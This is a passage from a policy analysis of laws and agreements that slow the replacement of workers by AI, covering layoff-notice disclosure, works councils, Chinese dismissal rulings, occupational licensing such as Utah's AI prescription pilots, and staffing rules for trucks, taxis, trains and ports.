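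Employers are much more open about AI elsewhere. Giella cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced job cuts and the reasons employers give for them. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. These figures cover the whole country and include plans that firms may never carry out, so they can't be compared directly with New York's notices. But if just one in twenty of the companies that filed in New York had cited AI, the state would have received eight such notices.

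#### State laws enacted in 2026

California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, asks for more detail than New York does. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), it applies when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing jobs. The employer must then put a statement at the top of its notice that the notice concerns a technology displacement. It must also report:

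- how many people it is laying off because of automation, in which occupations and where
- which of their job functions it will automate
- what type of AI or other technology it is using

The state will publish summaries of these notices and a quarterly total. The law does not change the 60-day notice period, the size thresholds or the penalties (Littler, *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, 2026). The penalties are for failing to give notice, and it is doubtful whether they apply to an employer that gives notice on time but does not mention AI. Giella gives July 2027 as the starting date, but the act names no date, and most California laws passed in 2026 take effect on January 1, 2027.

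The bill was originally much stronger. An early version described by the law firm Ogletree would have required employers to give 90 days' notice if AI displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. By June the threshold had risen to 50 workers and the notice period had dropped to 60 days, according to Thomson Reuters (2026), and the requirement applied only to layoffs caused entirely by automation. The final law restored the broader test of cause but dropped the separate notice requirement. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

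An early draft would also have required notice when an employer stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. The legislature instead required the state's Employment Development Department to study how AI affects hiring and report by January 2028. The department may recommend a notice requirement. The dropped requirement was probably the most useful part of the draft for measuring AI's effect on employment, because the payroll data show fewer young people being hired rather than more being dismissed.

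Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that requires employers to disclose in their WARN notices whether layoffs are related to AI or other technological change. Giella reports that it took effect in October. New York's legislature passed a bill in June that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The bill's sponsors were still asking Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it in late August.

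#### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* in November 2025. It would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter. The department would write rules on whether other large companies must report too. Each report would state how many people the employer had laid off, hired or begun retraining because of AI, and how many positions it had decided not to fill.

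The last number would include some automation that WARN notices miss, but it covers only positions that somebody held during the previous quarter. An insurer that replaces five departing clerks with AI would report five unfilled positions, but one that uses AI instead of hiring ten additional clerks would report none. The bill contains no penalty for filing a false report or failing to report.

Representatives Steven Horsford, Sara Jacobs and James Moylan introduced a matching House bill in June 2026. The Senate's AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which Republican Jim Banks introduced in December 2025 with senators from both parties, would change the WARN Act itself. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, an employer would have to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, estimate the percentage of jobs lost to it and describe any efforts to retrain workers. The Labor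 Department would have 300 days to issue guidance on how to judge AI's role.

A Senate subcommittee discussed the PREPARE Act in July 2026, but Congress has not passed any of these bills. Like the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, they will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

#### Why employers hide or exaggerate AI's role

An employer gains nothing by ticking the AI box on New York's WARN notice. Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) quotes the company's chief executive, Sarah Rodehorst, on the "real reputational risk" of blaming AI for a layoff. A ticked box could also help a union in negotiations or a dismissed worker's lawyer in court. If a government later taxed replacement by AI, it would be evidence of how much tax the firm owed.

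Blaming AI for layoffs can help a company with investors, because job cuts that follow from new technology make it look well run, while falling sales or excessive hiring make it look badly run. Horsford complains in a press release from his office (2026) that too many companies use AI "as cover" for pushing workers out. The same company might therefore exaggerate AI's role on an earnings call and leave it out of a state form.

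Some employers may not know what to answer. Suppose an insurer dismisses 100 clerks, 40 because AI has taken over their work, 30 because customers left, and 30 to pay for its new AI system. It could reasonably attribute 40 or 70 of these layoffs to AI, and an executive who regards the lost customers as the main problem might say that AI was not a substantial cause. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." In discussing the federal bills, GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* also questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

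Clearer definitions would help firms that want to answer truthfully. They would not change the incentive to hide AI's role in layoffs, and a regulator would need access to a firm's internal plans to prove that its answer was false. A disclosure duty could slow replacement only by embarrassing firms, and New York's experience suggests that firms avoid the embarrassment by not disclosing.

### Negotiating before dismissing anyone

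#### Works councils in Germany

In Germany, employees can elect a works council, which represents them at their workplace and is legally separate from a union. Fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces have one, but those that do tend to be large. The employer must inform the council in good time about plans to use AI and discuss the effects on employees with it. Under a 2021 law, a council that has to assess an AI system can bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense.

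The council cannot veto an AI system on the grounds that it will replace people. Its strongest right over technology is that an employer needs its agreement to introduce any system capable of monitoring employees' behavior or performance. Courts apply this rule to most software that records what its users do. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides.

This gives councils more control over AI that assists workers than over AI that replaces them. A tool that helps clerks write letters usually logs what each clerk does, so using it requires the council's agreement, but a system that settles claims without a clerk may have no employee to monitor. The right has limits even for assisting tools. In January 2024 the Hamburg labor court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts, because the employer could not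 see what they did there.

When the company moves on to layoffs, the council has stronger rights. In a company with more than 20 employees, major changes such as large staff cuts or fundamentally new working methods require two negotiations. The first covers whether, when and how the company will make the change. The company must seriously try to reach an agreement, but it can go ahead without one. The second produces a "social plan" to compensate the workers who lose out. Here the conciliation committee can usually impose terms on the employer. A common rule of thumb for compensation is half a month's pay per year of service.

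A company that skips the first negotiation may have to pay dismissed workers up to a year's pay, or more if they are older and long-serving. Some regional courts, but not all, will also order it to stop dismissals until it has negotiated. The company must also consult the council before each dismissal, or the dismissal is void. The negotiations can take months, but a company can start them while it is still testing the AI system.

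It is uncertain whether works councils slow the adoption of technology. Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes found in 2019 that German workplaces with councils had less digital technology than comparable ones without. Where many employees did physically demanding work, however, workplaces with councils had more. Councils may resist machines that threaten jobs and welcome those that make hard jobs easier, but other differences between the workplaces could also explain the results.

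#### Dismissal rulings in China

Chinese law lets an employer end a contract if a major change in "objective circumstances" makes it impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. Employers have argued that AI is such a change. In December 2025, Beijing's labor authorities published an arbitration ruling that rejected this argument. A company that had collected map data by hand switched to an automated system, closed the department and dismissed a worker who had been there since 2009. The arbitrators found that the company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive, so the change was not an outside event and the company could not make the worker bear the risk.

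The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court reached a similar conclusion in a case that became public in spring 2026. A technology company had employed a man to check the output of AI models. When it no longer needed him in that job, it offered him another that paid 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and dismissed him when he refused. The court held that replacement by AI was not a lawful ground for the dismissal and that the offer was not a reasonable alternative.

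These rulings are narrower than the ban on replacing workers with AI that news headlines described. Unlike American courts, Chinese courts do not have to follow earlier cases, though published examples guide them. A separate article of the same law allows mass layoffs because of major technological innovation if the employer first tries to change workers' contracts, consults the union or staff, and reports its plan to the authorities. An employer can also dismiss workers and pay compensation. Ordinary severance is one month's pay per year of service, and an unlawful dismissal costs twice as much unless the worker insists on getting the job back.

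### What advance notice does for workers

The best evidence on notice comes from Sweden. Workers there are entitled to one to six months' notice, depending on how long they have been with their employer. Many agreements for private-sector white-collar staff add six months for workers aged at least 55 with ten years of service. Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues (2024), in *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency*, used this age limit to measure the effects of longer notice. In layoffs between 2005 and 2016, they compared workers who received notice shortly before turning 55 with those who received it shortly after. The two groups had similar earnings in the years before, so later differences should be due to the rule.

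| Outcome | Effect of being just over 55 |
|---|---|
| Notice received | 2.6 months more, from 6.7 months |
| Severance | About half a month's pay more |
| Time with the old employer | 1.3 months more |
| Time without work over two years | About 1.2 months less |
| Wage in the first new job | About 3% higher |

Notice rose by less than six months, partly because not everyone over 55 qualified and partly because some employers paid workers to leave sooner. Workers with longer notice started their new jobs at about the same time as the others, but more of them moved directly from one job to the next. Their wages were higher at first, but those with shorter notice caught up within two years.

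Cederlöf and colleagues then separated the effect of notice from that of severance. They used the fact that workers under 55 received more severance when many of the coworkers laid off with them were over 55, presumably because unions negotiated for the whole group. One additional month of notice reduced time without work by 0.6 months and raised the wage in the next job by 1.7%. Severance of about one month's pay lengthened time without work by 1.5 months and had no clear effect on wages.

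The older US studies reached similar conclusions, though they compared workers who may have differed in other respects. Ronald Ehrenberg and George Jakubson found in the 1980s that people with advance notice were more likely to avoid unemployment, but those who did become unemployed found work no faster than people without notice.

Notice has costs too. Workers who know they are leaving search for jobs during working hours and have less reason to work hard. Cederlöf and colleagues estimate that a notified worker's output falls by 37%, the average of estimates that range from about 28% to 46%. The employer also keeps some people after their work has stopped being worthwhile. In months of the worker's pay, the result for the Swedish extension is:

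| Item | Months of pay |
|---|---|
| Better jobs and less time without work | +1.16 |
| Lower output during notice | −0.49 |
| Keeping workers too long | −0.38 |
| Net effect on production | +0.29 |

The 95% range for the net gain is about −0.4 to +1.0. The estimate excludes any reduction in hiring by employers that expect to give longer notice.

In this calculation, telling workers early produces the gain, and keeping them in the old job is a loss. A law that made employers share their plans sooner, without changing the date of dismissal, would produce most of the benefit at a lower cost, but it would not slow the replacement of workers. Employers usually know well in advance that AI will replace workers, because they have to test the system first, so early warning should be easier to give than in a sudden downturn.

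It is less clear how far the Swedish results apply to AI. The workers were in their fifties, had often been with their employer for many years and already received more than six months' notice, compared with two months in the United States. They could also look for similar jobs elsewhere. If AI replaces the same occupation at many firms at once, a clerk will gain less from using her notice period to apply for other clerical jobs.

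### How much these duties slow replacement

A firm can give notice while it prepares to replace its workers, so a notice requirement may not delay layoffs. If an insurer needs nine months to connect an AI system to its records and test it, the insurer can give 60 days' notice in the seventh month and dismiss the clerks as soon as the system is ready. Even a six-month notice requirement would not delay the dismissals. A 60-day requirement delays layoffs by the full 60 days only when a firm decides suddenly or keeps its plans from staff until the system works.

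Notice can still delay replacement slightly by making it more expensive. The table uses the assumptions of the layoff tax example, in which the worker costs $50,000 a year and the price of AI halves every year. The worker in the table has ten years of service.

| Duty | Cost to the firm | Delay due to the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days' notice, with output down 37% | $3,100 | 7 days |
| Maximum federal back pay for giving no notice | $8,200 | 18 days |
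| New Jersey severance | $9,600 | 10 days |
| German social plan at half a month per year | $20,800 | 22 days |
| Lawful severance in China | $41,700 | 46 days |
| Unlawful dismissal in China | $83,300 | 96 days |

Severance delays replacement less than a fixed charge of the same size because it grows with each year the worker stays, which gives the firm a reason to replace the worker sooner. This is why New Jersey's severance delays replacement for a shorter time than federal back pay, even though it costs more. Even the Chinese penalty, at 20 months' pay, delays replacement by only about three months if AI prices halve every year, or about six months if they halve every two years.

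A government could require a year's notice instead of 60 days. Assuming the same loss of output, this would cost the firm about $18,500. That cost would delay replacement by about 40 days, in addition to any time spent waiting out the notice period. But like a layoff tax, the requirement would give firms a reason to use contractors or leave positions empty, and current U.S. law wouldn't require them to disclose that they were doing either.

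## Licensing products and occupations

Licensing rules determine whether an AI system may do certain work at all, so they can stop a firm earlier than a notice requirement, which takes effect once the firm has decided to replace people. Under product licensing, a regulator must approve a system before anyone may sell it or use it for a particular purpose, as with a new drug. Occupational licensing reserves certain tasks for qualified people, so it can exclude AI even if the law doesn't mention it. Most of the laws that limit AI in medicine and legal practice are occupational licensing laws, and many are older than computers.

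### What a license adds to the cost of a machine

A seller pays a fixed sum to get a product approved and has to recover it from customers. Suppose approval of an AI product for insurance claims costs $10 million. Spread over ten million claims, that adds $1 per claim. For the $20 claim with $8 in integration and supervision costs, the extra $1 delays replacement by about 46 days if the product's price halves every year. Spread over 500,000 claims, approval adds $20 per claim, and no insurer would buy the product. Product licensing therefore does little to slow mass-market products, but it can keep out small suppliers and products for small occupations.

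Review also takes time. A single review works like a temporary ban, but if a regulator must approve every new version and takes a year each time, firms always use last year's product. If AI gets cheaper only through new versions, every task then moves to machines a year later than it would without review, the same delay as under a 100% tax.

An occupational license that requires a qualified person to do the whole task is a prohibition. Many licensing rules require only that a qualified person check the result and take responsibility for it, which adds to m. Suppose a physician paid $120 an hour takes ten minutes to renew a prescription, which costs $20, and four minutes to check a renewal prepared by an AI system, which costs $8. Even if the system were free, she would spend 40% as long on each renewal as before. If she had to check only 5–10% of renewals, her total time on them would fall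 to 2–4% of what it was. The number of physicians needed therefore depends mostly on how much of the work they have to check, which regulators usually decide on safety grounds.

### Legal advice

Every US state restricts the practice of law to licensed lawyers, though the definition of practicing law varies by state. Usually a company may sell blank forms and general information but may not tell a particular customer which form to use and what to write on it. In January 1999 a federal court in Texas applied such a rule to Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for preparing wills and contracts, and barred its sale in the state. Within months the Texas legislature changed the law to allow legal software with a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice.

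Courts have been less willing to make exceptions. The nonprofit Upsolve wanted to train volunteers who weren't lawyers to help New Yorkers respond to debt lawsuits. In 2022, a federal judge blocked New York from enforcing its licensing rules against the program on free speech grounds. An appeals court overturned that order in September 2025 and told the judge to apply a less demanding test to the rules. A company whose AI gave the same advice could expect at least as much difficulty.

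Utah has gone furthest in relaxing these rules. Since 2020 its Supreme Court has let approved companies provide legal services through software or non-lawyers, while it monitors complaints. The experiment is due to end in August 2027. Arizona has allowed non-lawyers to own law firms since 2021, but only licensed people can give legal advice.

None of these rules prevents a law firm from using AI in place of paralegals or junior lawyers. The lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for it whether a junior colleague or an AI system drafted it, and courts have fined lawyers for citing cases that AI invented. Licensing protects the job of the lawyer who signs, but not the jobs of those who assist. It also does not stop people from representing themselves with a chatbot's help. Legal work may therefore lose entry-level jobs even where the ban on unlicensed practice is strict.

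### AI therapy in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly wrote the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* with AI in mind. The act, in force since August 1, 2025, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records, but they need the client's written consent if it records or transcribes a session. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect emotions or make treatment decisions on its own. AI may draft a treatment plan only if a professional reviews and approves it. The professional is fully responsible for everything the system produces.

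Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $10,000. If a clinic pays a therapist $100 per session and could use AI for almost nothing, the maximum penalty would cancel the savings if the state penalized one AI session in 100. This assumes that each session counts as a separate violation, which the act does not specify.

The act exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials that are not presented as therapy. The exemption mentions only "materials" and "resources", but a general-purpose chatbot that discusses a user's anxiety without calling it therapy may also fall outside the ban. If it does, clients can still use a chatbot instead of a therapist, even though clinics cannot make that substitution.

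Silverboard and Santana (2025) write in *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy* that legislators acted partly because of reports that chatbots had given harmful advice. The act's stated purpose is to protect consumers, and it does not mention employment. But the announcement quoted by Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025) openly listed "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers" among the law's aims. The social workers' association called the law a win for "public protection and professional integrity" in a press release from the state's licensing department, IDFPR (2025).

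Utah regulates mental health chatbots without reserving the work for people. Its 2025 law requires the chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits what companies may do with users' personal information. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* reports that the state had already made an agreement with ElizaChat, which has a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers.

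### AI prescriptions in Utah

Utah also lets AI renew prescriptions, under a program that temporarily waives rules so that a company can test a product. In effect, the program exempts one product from occupational licensing and licenses the product instead. Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a service that charges $4 and covers about 190 medicines. A video visit with one of Doctronic's physicians costs $39.

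The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025. The system may renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. Physicians check its work in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
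2. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each renewal afterward.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals every month.

Most of the physicians' work disappears in the step from the second phase to the third. In the example above, that step would cut a physician's time per renewal from four minutes to between 12 and 24 seconds.

Every prescription still carries a physician's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that patients can sue for malpractice as before and that companies must self-insure or buy coverage for the AI's errors. But under the Doctronic agreement, the state will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on renewals the system authorizes. The name gives patients someone to hold responsible, but the physician may not have looked at their case.

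#### A dispute over who decides

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the program only after it had started. In an April letter, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it, arguing that a clinician must reassess doses, side effects and interactions at every refill. They warned that patients who keep refilling without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that a physician was still approving every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. The board has since set up a working group that reviews proposals with the state.

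The early results are inconclusive. In its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits after about three months. Nonalgorithmic cites state records showing 2,317 requests from January through September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Doctronic says its system agreed with physicians 97% of the time.

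The state has also lengthened the first phase by requiring 250 filled prescriptions in each group of medicines, instead of 250 in total. The agreement lists at least nine classes of medicines. If these are the groups and only completed renewals count, the groups together need at least 2,250 renewals. At the pace of the first nine months, that would take nearly three years, longer than the agreement's one-year term and one-year extension combined. The first term ended in October 2026, but the service was apparently still running in mid-November.

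Meanwhile, the state has approved more ambitious pilots. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one by Nolla Health, whose system can issue first prescriptions for acne creams. A physician approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the system issues them, and does a daily review of those it has issued to the next 500. The pilot runs until October 2027. Two other pilots, for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy, had not begun by early October.

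#### Federal law

Utah can waive only its own rules. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system may be a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that the agency has signaled that it does not plan to intervene.

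A bill in Congress would remove some of this uncertainty. The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe a drug if a state statute authorizes it to do so and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorized the technology. The system would thus need both an occupational license and a product license. The bill does not address who would be liable for the system's mistakes. PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as in committee. Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services at the state level.

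### What occupational licenses do to jobs and prices

Economists have mostly studied how licenses keep people, rather than machines, out of an occupation. Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared US occupations that some states license more widely than others. They estimated that licensing an occupation raises wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but reduces employment by 29%. Prices rise, but consumers also value the services more, which offsets about 80% of the increase. Licensing destroys about 12% of the value that the occupation creates for workers and consumers. Workers bear 70% of this loss, largely because higher wages do not fully compensate them for the required training.

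These estimates suggest that licensing is a poor way to protect employment, since it shrinks the occupation it covers. But they come from occupations that only some states license. Every state licenses physicians and lawyers, so the comparison provides little evidence about them. A rule that excluded only AI would also have a different effect, because it would not require people to complete extra training.

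A license can also speed up the replacement of the workers it is meant to protect if it raises their wages without clearly excluding AI. In the insurance example, raising the worker's cost from $20 to $23 would make the insurer switch to AI about four months earlier.

The evidence that licensing improves quality is mixed. In a study of an online platform, Chiara Farronato and colleagues found that stricter licensing of home repair trades raised prices without making customers more satisfied. Kleiner and others found that letting nurse practitioners work more independently of physicians lowered the price of a child's checkup by 3–16%, with no apparent harm to infants. But early twentieth-century laws requiring midwives to be licensed reduced maternal deaths by about 7%, according to D. Mark Anderson and colleagues. Licensing seems most useful where unqualified practitioners are common and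 their mistakes are serious, which is truer of some therapy chatbots than of routine refills.

### When AI does the work as well as the license holder

The argument for a safety license is that people without one do the work worse. If an AI system makes no more harmful mistakes than physicians do, reserving the work for physicians no longer makes patients safer, but patients still pay more and wait longer. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas, so some patients there who get a refill from an AI might otherwise have had none.

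It is hard to establish that an AI system is as good as a physician. Legion Health, which has a similar pilot in Utah, must exceed 98% agreement with physicians in its first 250 cases and 99% in the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's reported 97% would meet neither threshold. Even a system that passed could be dangerous, because an error that seriously harms one patient in 5,000 has a 78% chance of never appearing in 1,250 cases. Physicians might make such rare mistakes too, but different physicians would make different ones, whereas a flaw in a single AI system could affect all of its patients at once.

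Agreement with physicians is also a poor measure once AI is better than they are. In a study that Doctronic submitted to the state, its system and the clinicians chose the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases. Experts who reviewed the disagreements judged the system's performance superior in 36% of them. Counting every disagreement as an error would penalize the system when it was right and the physician was wrong. To learn which was safer, a regulator would have to compare patients' outcomes.

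Some reasons for requiring a person would still apply if an AI product performed as well as a physician. A patient may want someone who can explain a decision or lose a license over it, and a physician who checks the system's work may catch errors that either would miss alone. These reasons would justify a few human checks and clear liability, but not keeping as many physicians as before.

A legislature could still keep the restriction to protect jobs, though US courts disagree about whether this is a legitimate purpose. Two federal appeals courts struck down laws that allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets, because the laws did little except shield funeral directors from competition. Another upheld a similar law in Oklahoma and said that states may protect an industry if they choose. Licensing boards have less freedom than legislatures. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that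 North Carolina's dental board, which practicing dentists controlled, could face antitrust claims for driving non-dentists out of teeth whitening because the state did not actively supervise it. A medical board that excluded AI on its own authority would run a similar risk.

If a government defends a licensing rule with a safety argument it no longer believes, workers would also find it hard to plan, because they would not know whether the next successful trial would end their protection. An explicit job-protection rule could set an end date in advance to give workers time to retrain, but its supporters would have to justify the burden on patients and clients.

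### A license that tests for job losses

The United States already reviews the most capable AI models before release. A June 2026 executive order asks developers to give the government access up to 30 days in advance. The order calls this voluntary, but an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare describes the system as licensing in practice, because the government had also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. The review is about security, so a model could pass it and still replace thousands of clerks.

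To license products based on their effects on labor, a regulator would have to predict how many jobs each product would eliminate and create, and how quickly the affected workers would find other jobs. The most direct test would resemble a drug trial, with some firms receiving the product and others not. The trial would have to be large because firms grow and shrink for many reasons. If their annual employment growth typically varies by 20 percentage points, a regulator would need more than 3,000 firms to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2% effect on jobs. With prices halving every year, the product would cost half as much by the end of a one-year trial, and firms might use it quite differently.

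Even that trial could be misleading, because firms with the product might add staff by taking customers from firms without it. The product would then appear to create jobs while total employment fell. A product with many uses would also need a separate trial for each one. Physicians can prescribe an approved drug for a purpose the FDA never reviewed, and an employer could similarly buy an AI product approved for assisting clerks and use it to replace them.

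A regulator can judge a specific dismissal more easily than a product. In the Netherlands, an employer generally needs a permit from the employment agency UWV to dismiss a worker for economic reasons without the worker's agreement. The agency checks whether the job is really disappearing and whether the employer could retrain the worker or move them to another job. It usually lets the employer decide whether to adopt a technology. Review takes about four weeks, but the employer can subtract this time from the notice period as long as a month of notice remains, so the permit causes little delay. Many employers avoid the permit process by paying the worker to leave.

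Like a layoff tax, the Dutch permit does not apply when firms use AI instead of recruiting graduates. A regulator could close this gap by requiring a minimum number of people for a particular operation, regardless of who they are or what the machine can do.

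## Rules on deployment in particular industries

A deployment rule, such as a minimum crew for a train, can protect a position regardless of who holds it, so a firm cannot eliminate the position by waiting for the worker to leave. Governments and unions have written such rules for trucks, taxis, trains, ports, film production and supermarkets, but few researchers have measured their effects on jobs. The best evidence comes from gasoline stations, where New Jersey has required attendants since 1949. The requirement keeps people employed, and drivers pay for it through slightly higher prices.

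### How the main designs work

| Design | Example | What the firm can save |
|---|---|---|
| Required operator | A driver in every automated truck | No wages |
| Minimum staffing | One remote operator for every three taxis | Part of the wages |
| Cap on fleet or area | A fixed number of driverless cars in a city | All the wages, but only under the cap |
| Phased permits | Supervised tests before driverless service | Nothing until the last phase |
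| Union agreement | No fully automated port terminals | Whatever the two sides agree |

Suppose one person must supervise every n machines, and each machine does one worker's job. The firm then still pays 1/n of a wage per machine. Leaving out other integration costs, it saves money by switching when

c < W(1 − 1/n).

If a rule requires one worker for every machine, even a free machine saves no labor. If it requires one worker for every three machines, a machine has to cost less than two thirds of a worker's wage before switching saves the firm money. That delays adoption by seven months if machine costs halve every year. But vehicles and cranes get cheaper much more slowly than AI models. If their cost falls by a tenth each year, the same rule delays adoption by nearly four years. The rule also preserves one job in three after the firm switches.

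A cap limits the number of machines rather than the saving on each. Suppose a city has 5,000 taxi drivers, 300 of them leave the trade every year, and each driverless car replaces one driver. If the cap rises by 300 cars a year, no driver has to lose a job, but there are no openings for new drivers.

### Driverless trucks

California's legislature twice passed bills that would have required a trained person in every automated truck weighing more than about 10,000 pounds. Supporters, led by the Teamsters union, cited road safety and jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, in September 2023 and September 2024, arguing that the Department of Motor Vehicles already had the power to regulate these trucks. In his first veto he also told the state's labor agency to look for ways to soften the effect on employment.

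After the vetoes, California DMV rules still banned tests of heavy automated trucks. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reports that the department lifted this ban on April 28, 2026. In August it issued the first permits, to Aurora Innovation and Kodiak AI. A safety driver must stay behind the wheel, and the trucks may use roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less only on a direct route between destinations.

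Companies can later seek permits to deploy trucks without a driver, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026). A 2025 DMV draft would have required 500,000 miles of testing in each phase. If each truck drove 100,000 miles a year, a company with ten trucks would finish a phase's testing in six months, while one with two trucks would need two and a half years. Phased permits can therefore favor large developers over small ones.

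Teamsters California (2026) sued the DMV on August 5. The union argues that the department avoided its duty to study and publish the economic impact of driverless trucks, and failed to properly weigh the risk to other road users. It wants the court to repeal the rules. *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) reported in mid-August that testing was going ahead despite the suit.

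*The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) reports the union's claim that the rules could eventually put about 400,000 people out of work. California has about 200,000 heavy-truck drivers, so that figure would have to include many people in other occupations. The permits issued in August do not replace any drivers, since each truck still carries one.

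### Driverless taxis

Regulators have mostly justified limits on driverless taxis on safety grounds. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck in San Francisco, California's DMV had the company cut its fleet there to 50 cars by day and 150 at night. In October another Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and Cruise later recalled all 950 of its vehicles. The DMV could act quickly because Cruise's cars needed the department's permission to be on the road.

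Cities in the Northeast have been slower to allow driverless cars. In August 2025, New York City let Waymo test up to eight vehicles with a trained specialist behind the wheel. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow paid driverless rides elsewhere in the state, but withdrew the plan the next month. Boston city councilors proposed an ordinance in 2025 that would require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle, and the Teamsters supported it.

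China's national guidelines from December 2023 allow fully autonomous taxis to run without staff on board in areas that a city approves, if there is at least one remote operator for every three vehicles. Automated trucks generally need a person on board.

In Wuhan, Baidu had about 400 taxis without safety staff on board by August 2024. At the minimum ratio of one remote operator to three taxis, they would need 134 operators on duty at a time, compared with 400 drivers for ordinary taxis. Some rides started at 4 yuan, against 18 yuan for a taxi with a driver, and the low fares alarmed the city's taxi drivers. The ratio preserved some work, but not necessarily for those drivers, since remote operators can work in an office far from where the taxis run.

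### Train crews

Since 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) has required at least two crew members on most US trains. The rule's stated purpose is safety. A railroad can apply to run a train with one person if it submits a risk assessment, and the rule has exceptions for some small railroads and low-risk operations. Most freight trains already had two people on board, so the rule mainly prevents future cuts, much as the agreement that kept firemen on diesel locomotives did.

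There is little evidence for the safety claim. When the FRA first proposed a crew rule in 2016, it acknowledged that it had no reliable statistics comparing the safety of one-person and larger crews. It abandoned the proposal in 2019, but a federal appeals court threw out that decision in 2021, and the agency started again.

Supporters of two-person crew rules for trains often cite the 2013 disaster in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, where a runaway oil train killed 47 people after its only crew member had parked it for the night. Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second person would have prevented it. The train that derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023 had three people on board. A conductor may be more useful after something goes wrong, for instance by inspecting a stopped train or separating cars that block a crossing.

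Many European railroads run freight trains with a single driver, but their trains are usually much shorter, so the comparison is also inconclusive.

By August 2026, a divided Eleventh Circuit had upheld the Federal Railroad Administration's (FRA) train crew size rule, according to Law360's *Split 11th Circ. Upholds FRA's Train Crew Size Rule*. The majority found that the FRA had reasonably justified its safety rationale. Courts give agencies some room to act under uncertainty, so the ruling does not establish that two-person crews make trains safer.

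### The 2025 port contract

The International Longshoremen's Association struck at East and Gulf Coast ports for three days in October 2024. In February 2025, its members ratified a new contract that runs until September 30, 2030. The contract raises wages by about 62% over six years, and longshoremen continue to receive container royalties.

The contract keeps an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and on equipment that works without human interaction. Employers must agree with the union on staffing before they introduce semi-automated equipment. This includes cranes that stack containers by themselves while a person in a control room handles the last few feet. Press accounts described a promise to add a union worker for each new crane of this kind.

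The union gave no reason for these terms other than protecting jobs. Employers can still automate where a machine is worth having even with the extra worker, for example because it stacks containers more densely on scarce land. A terminal that wanted the crane only to save wages would have much less reason to buy it.

The main risk for longshoremen is that ports outside the contract become cheaper. Shippers can send some Asian cargo through the West Coast or Canada and then by rail. They have fewer good alternatives for cargo bound for Georgia or Florida, so the union can demand more there before it loses work.

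### Writers, actors and supermarket cashiers

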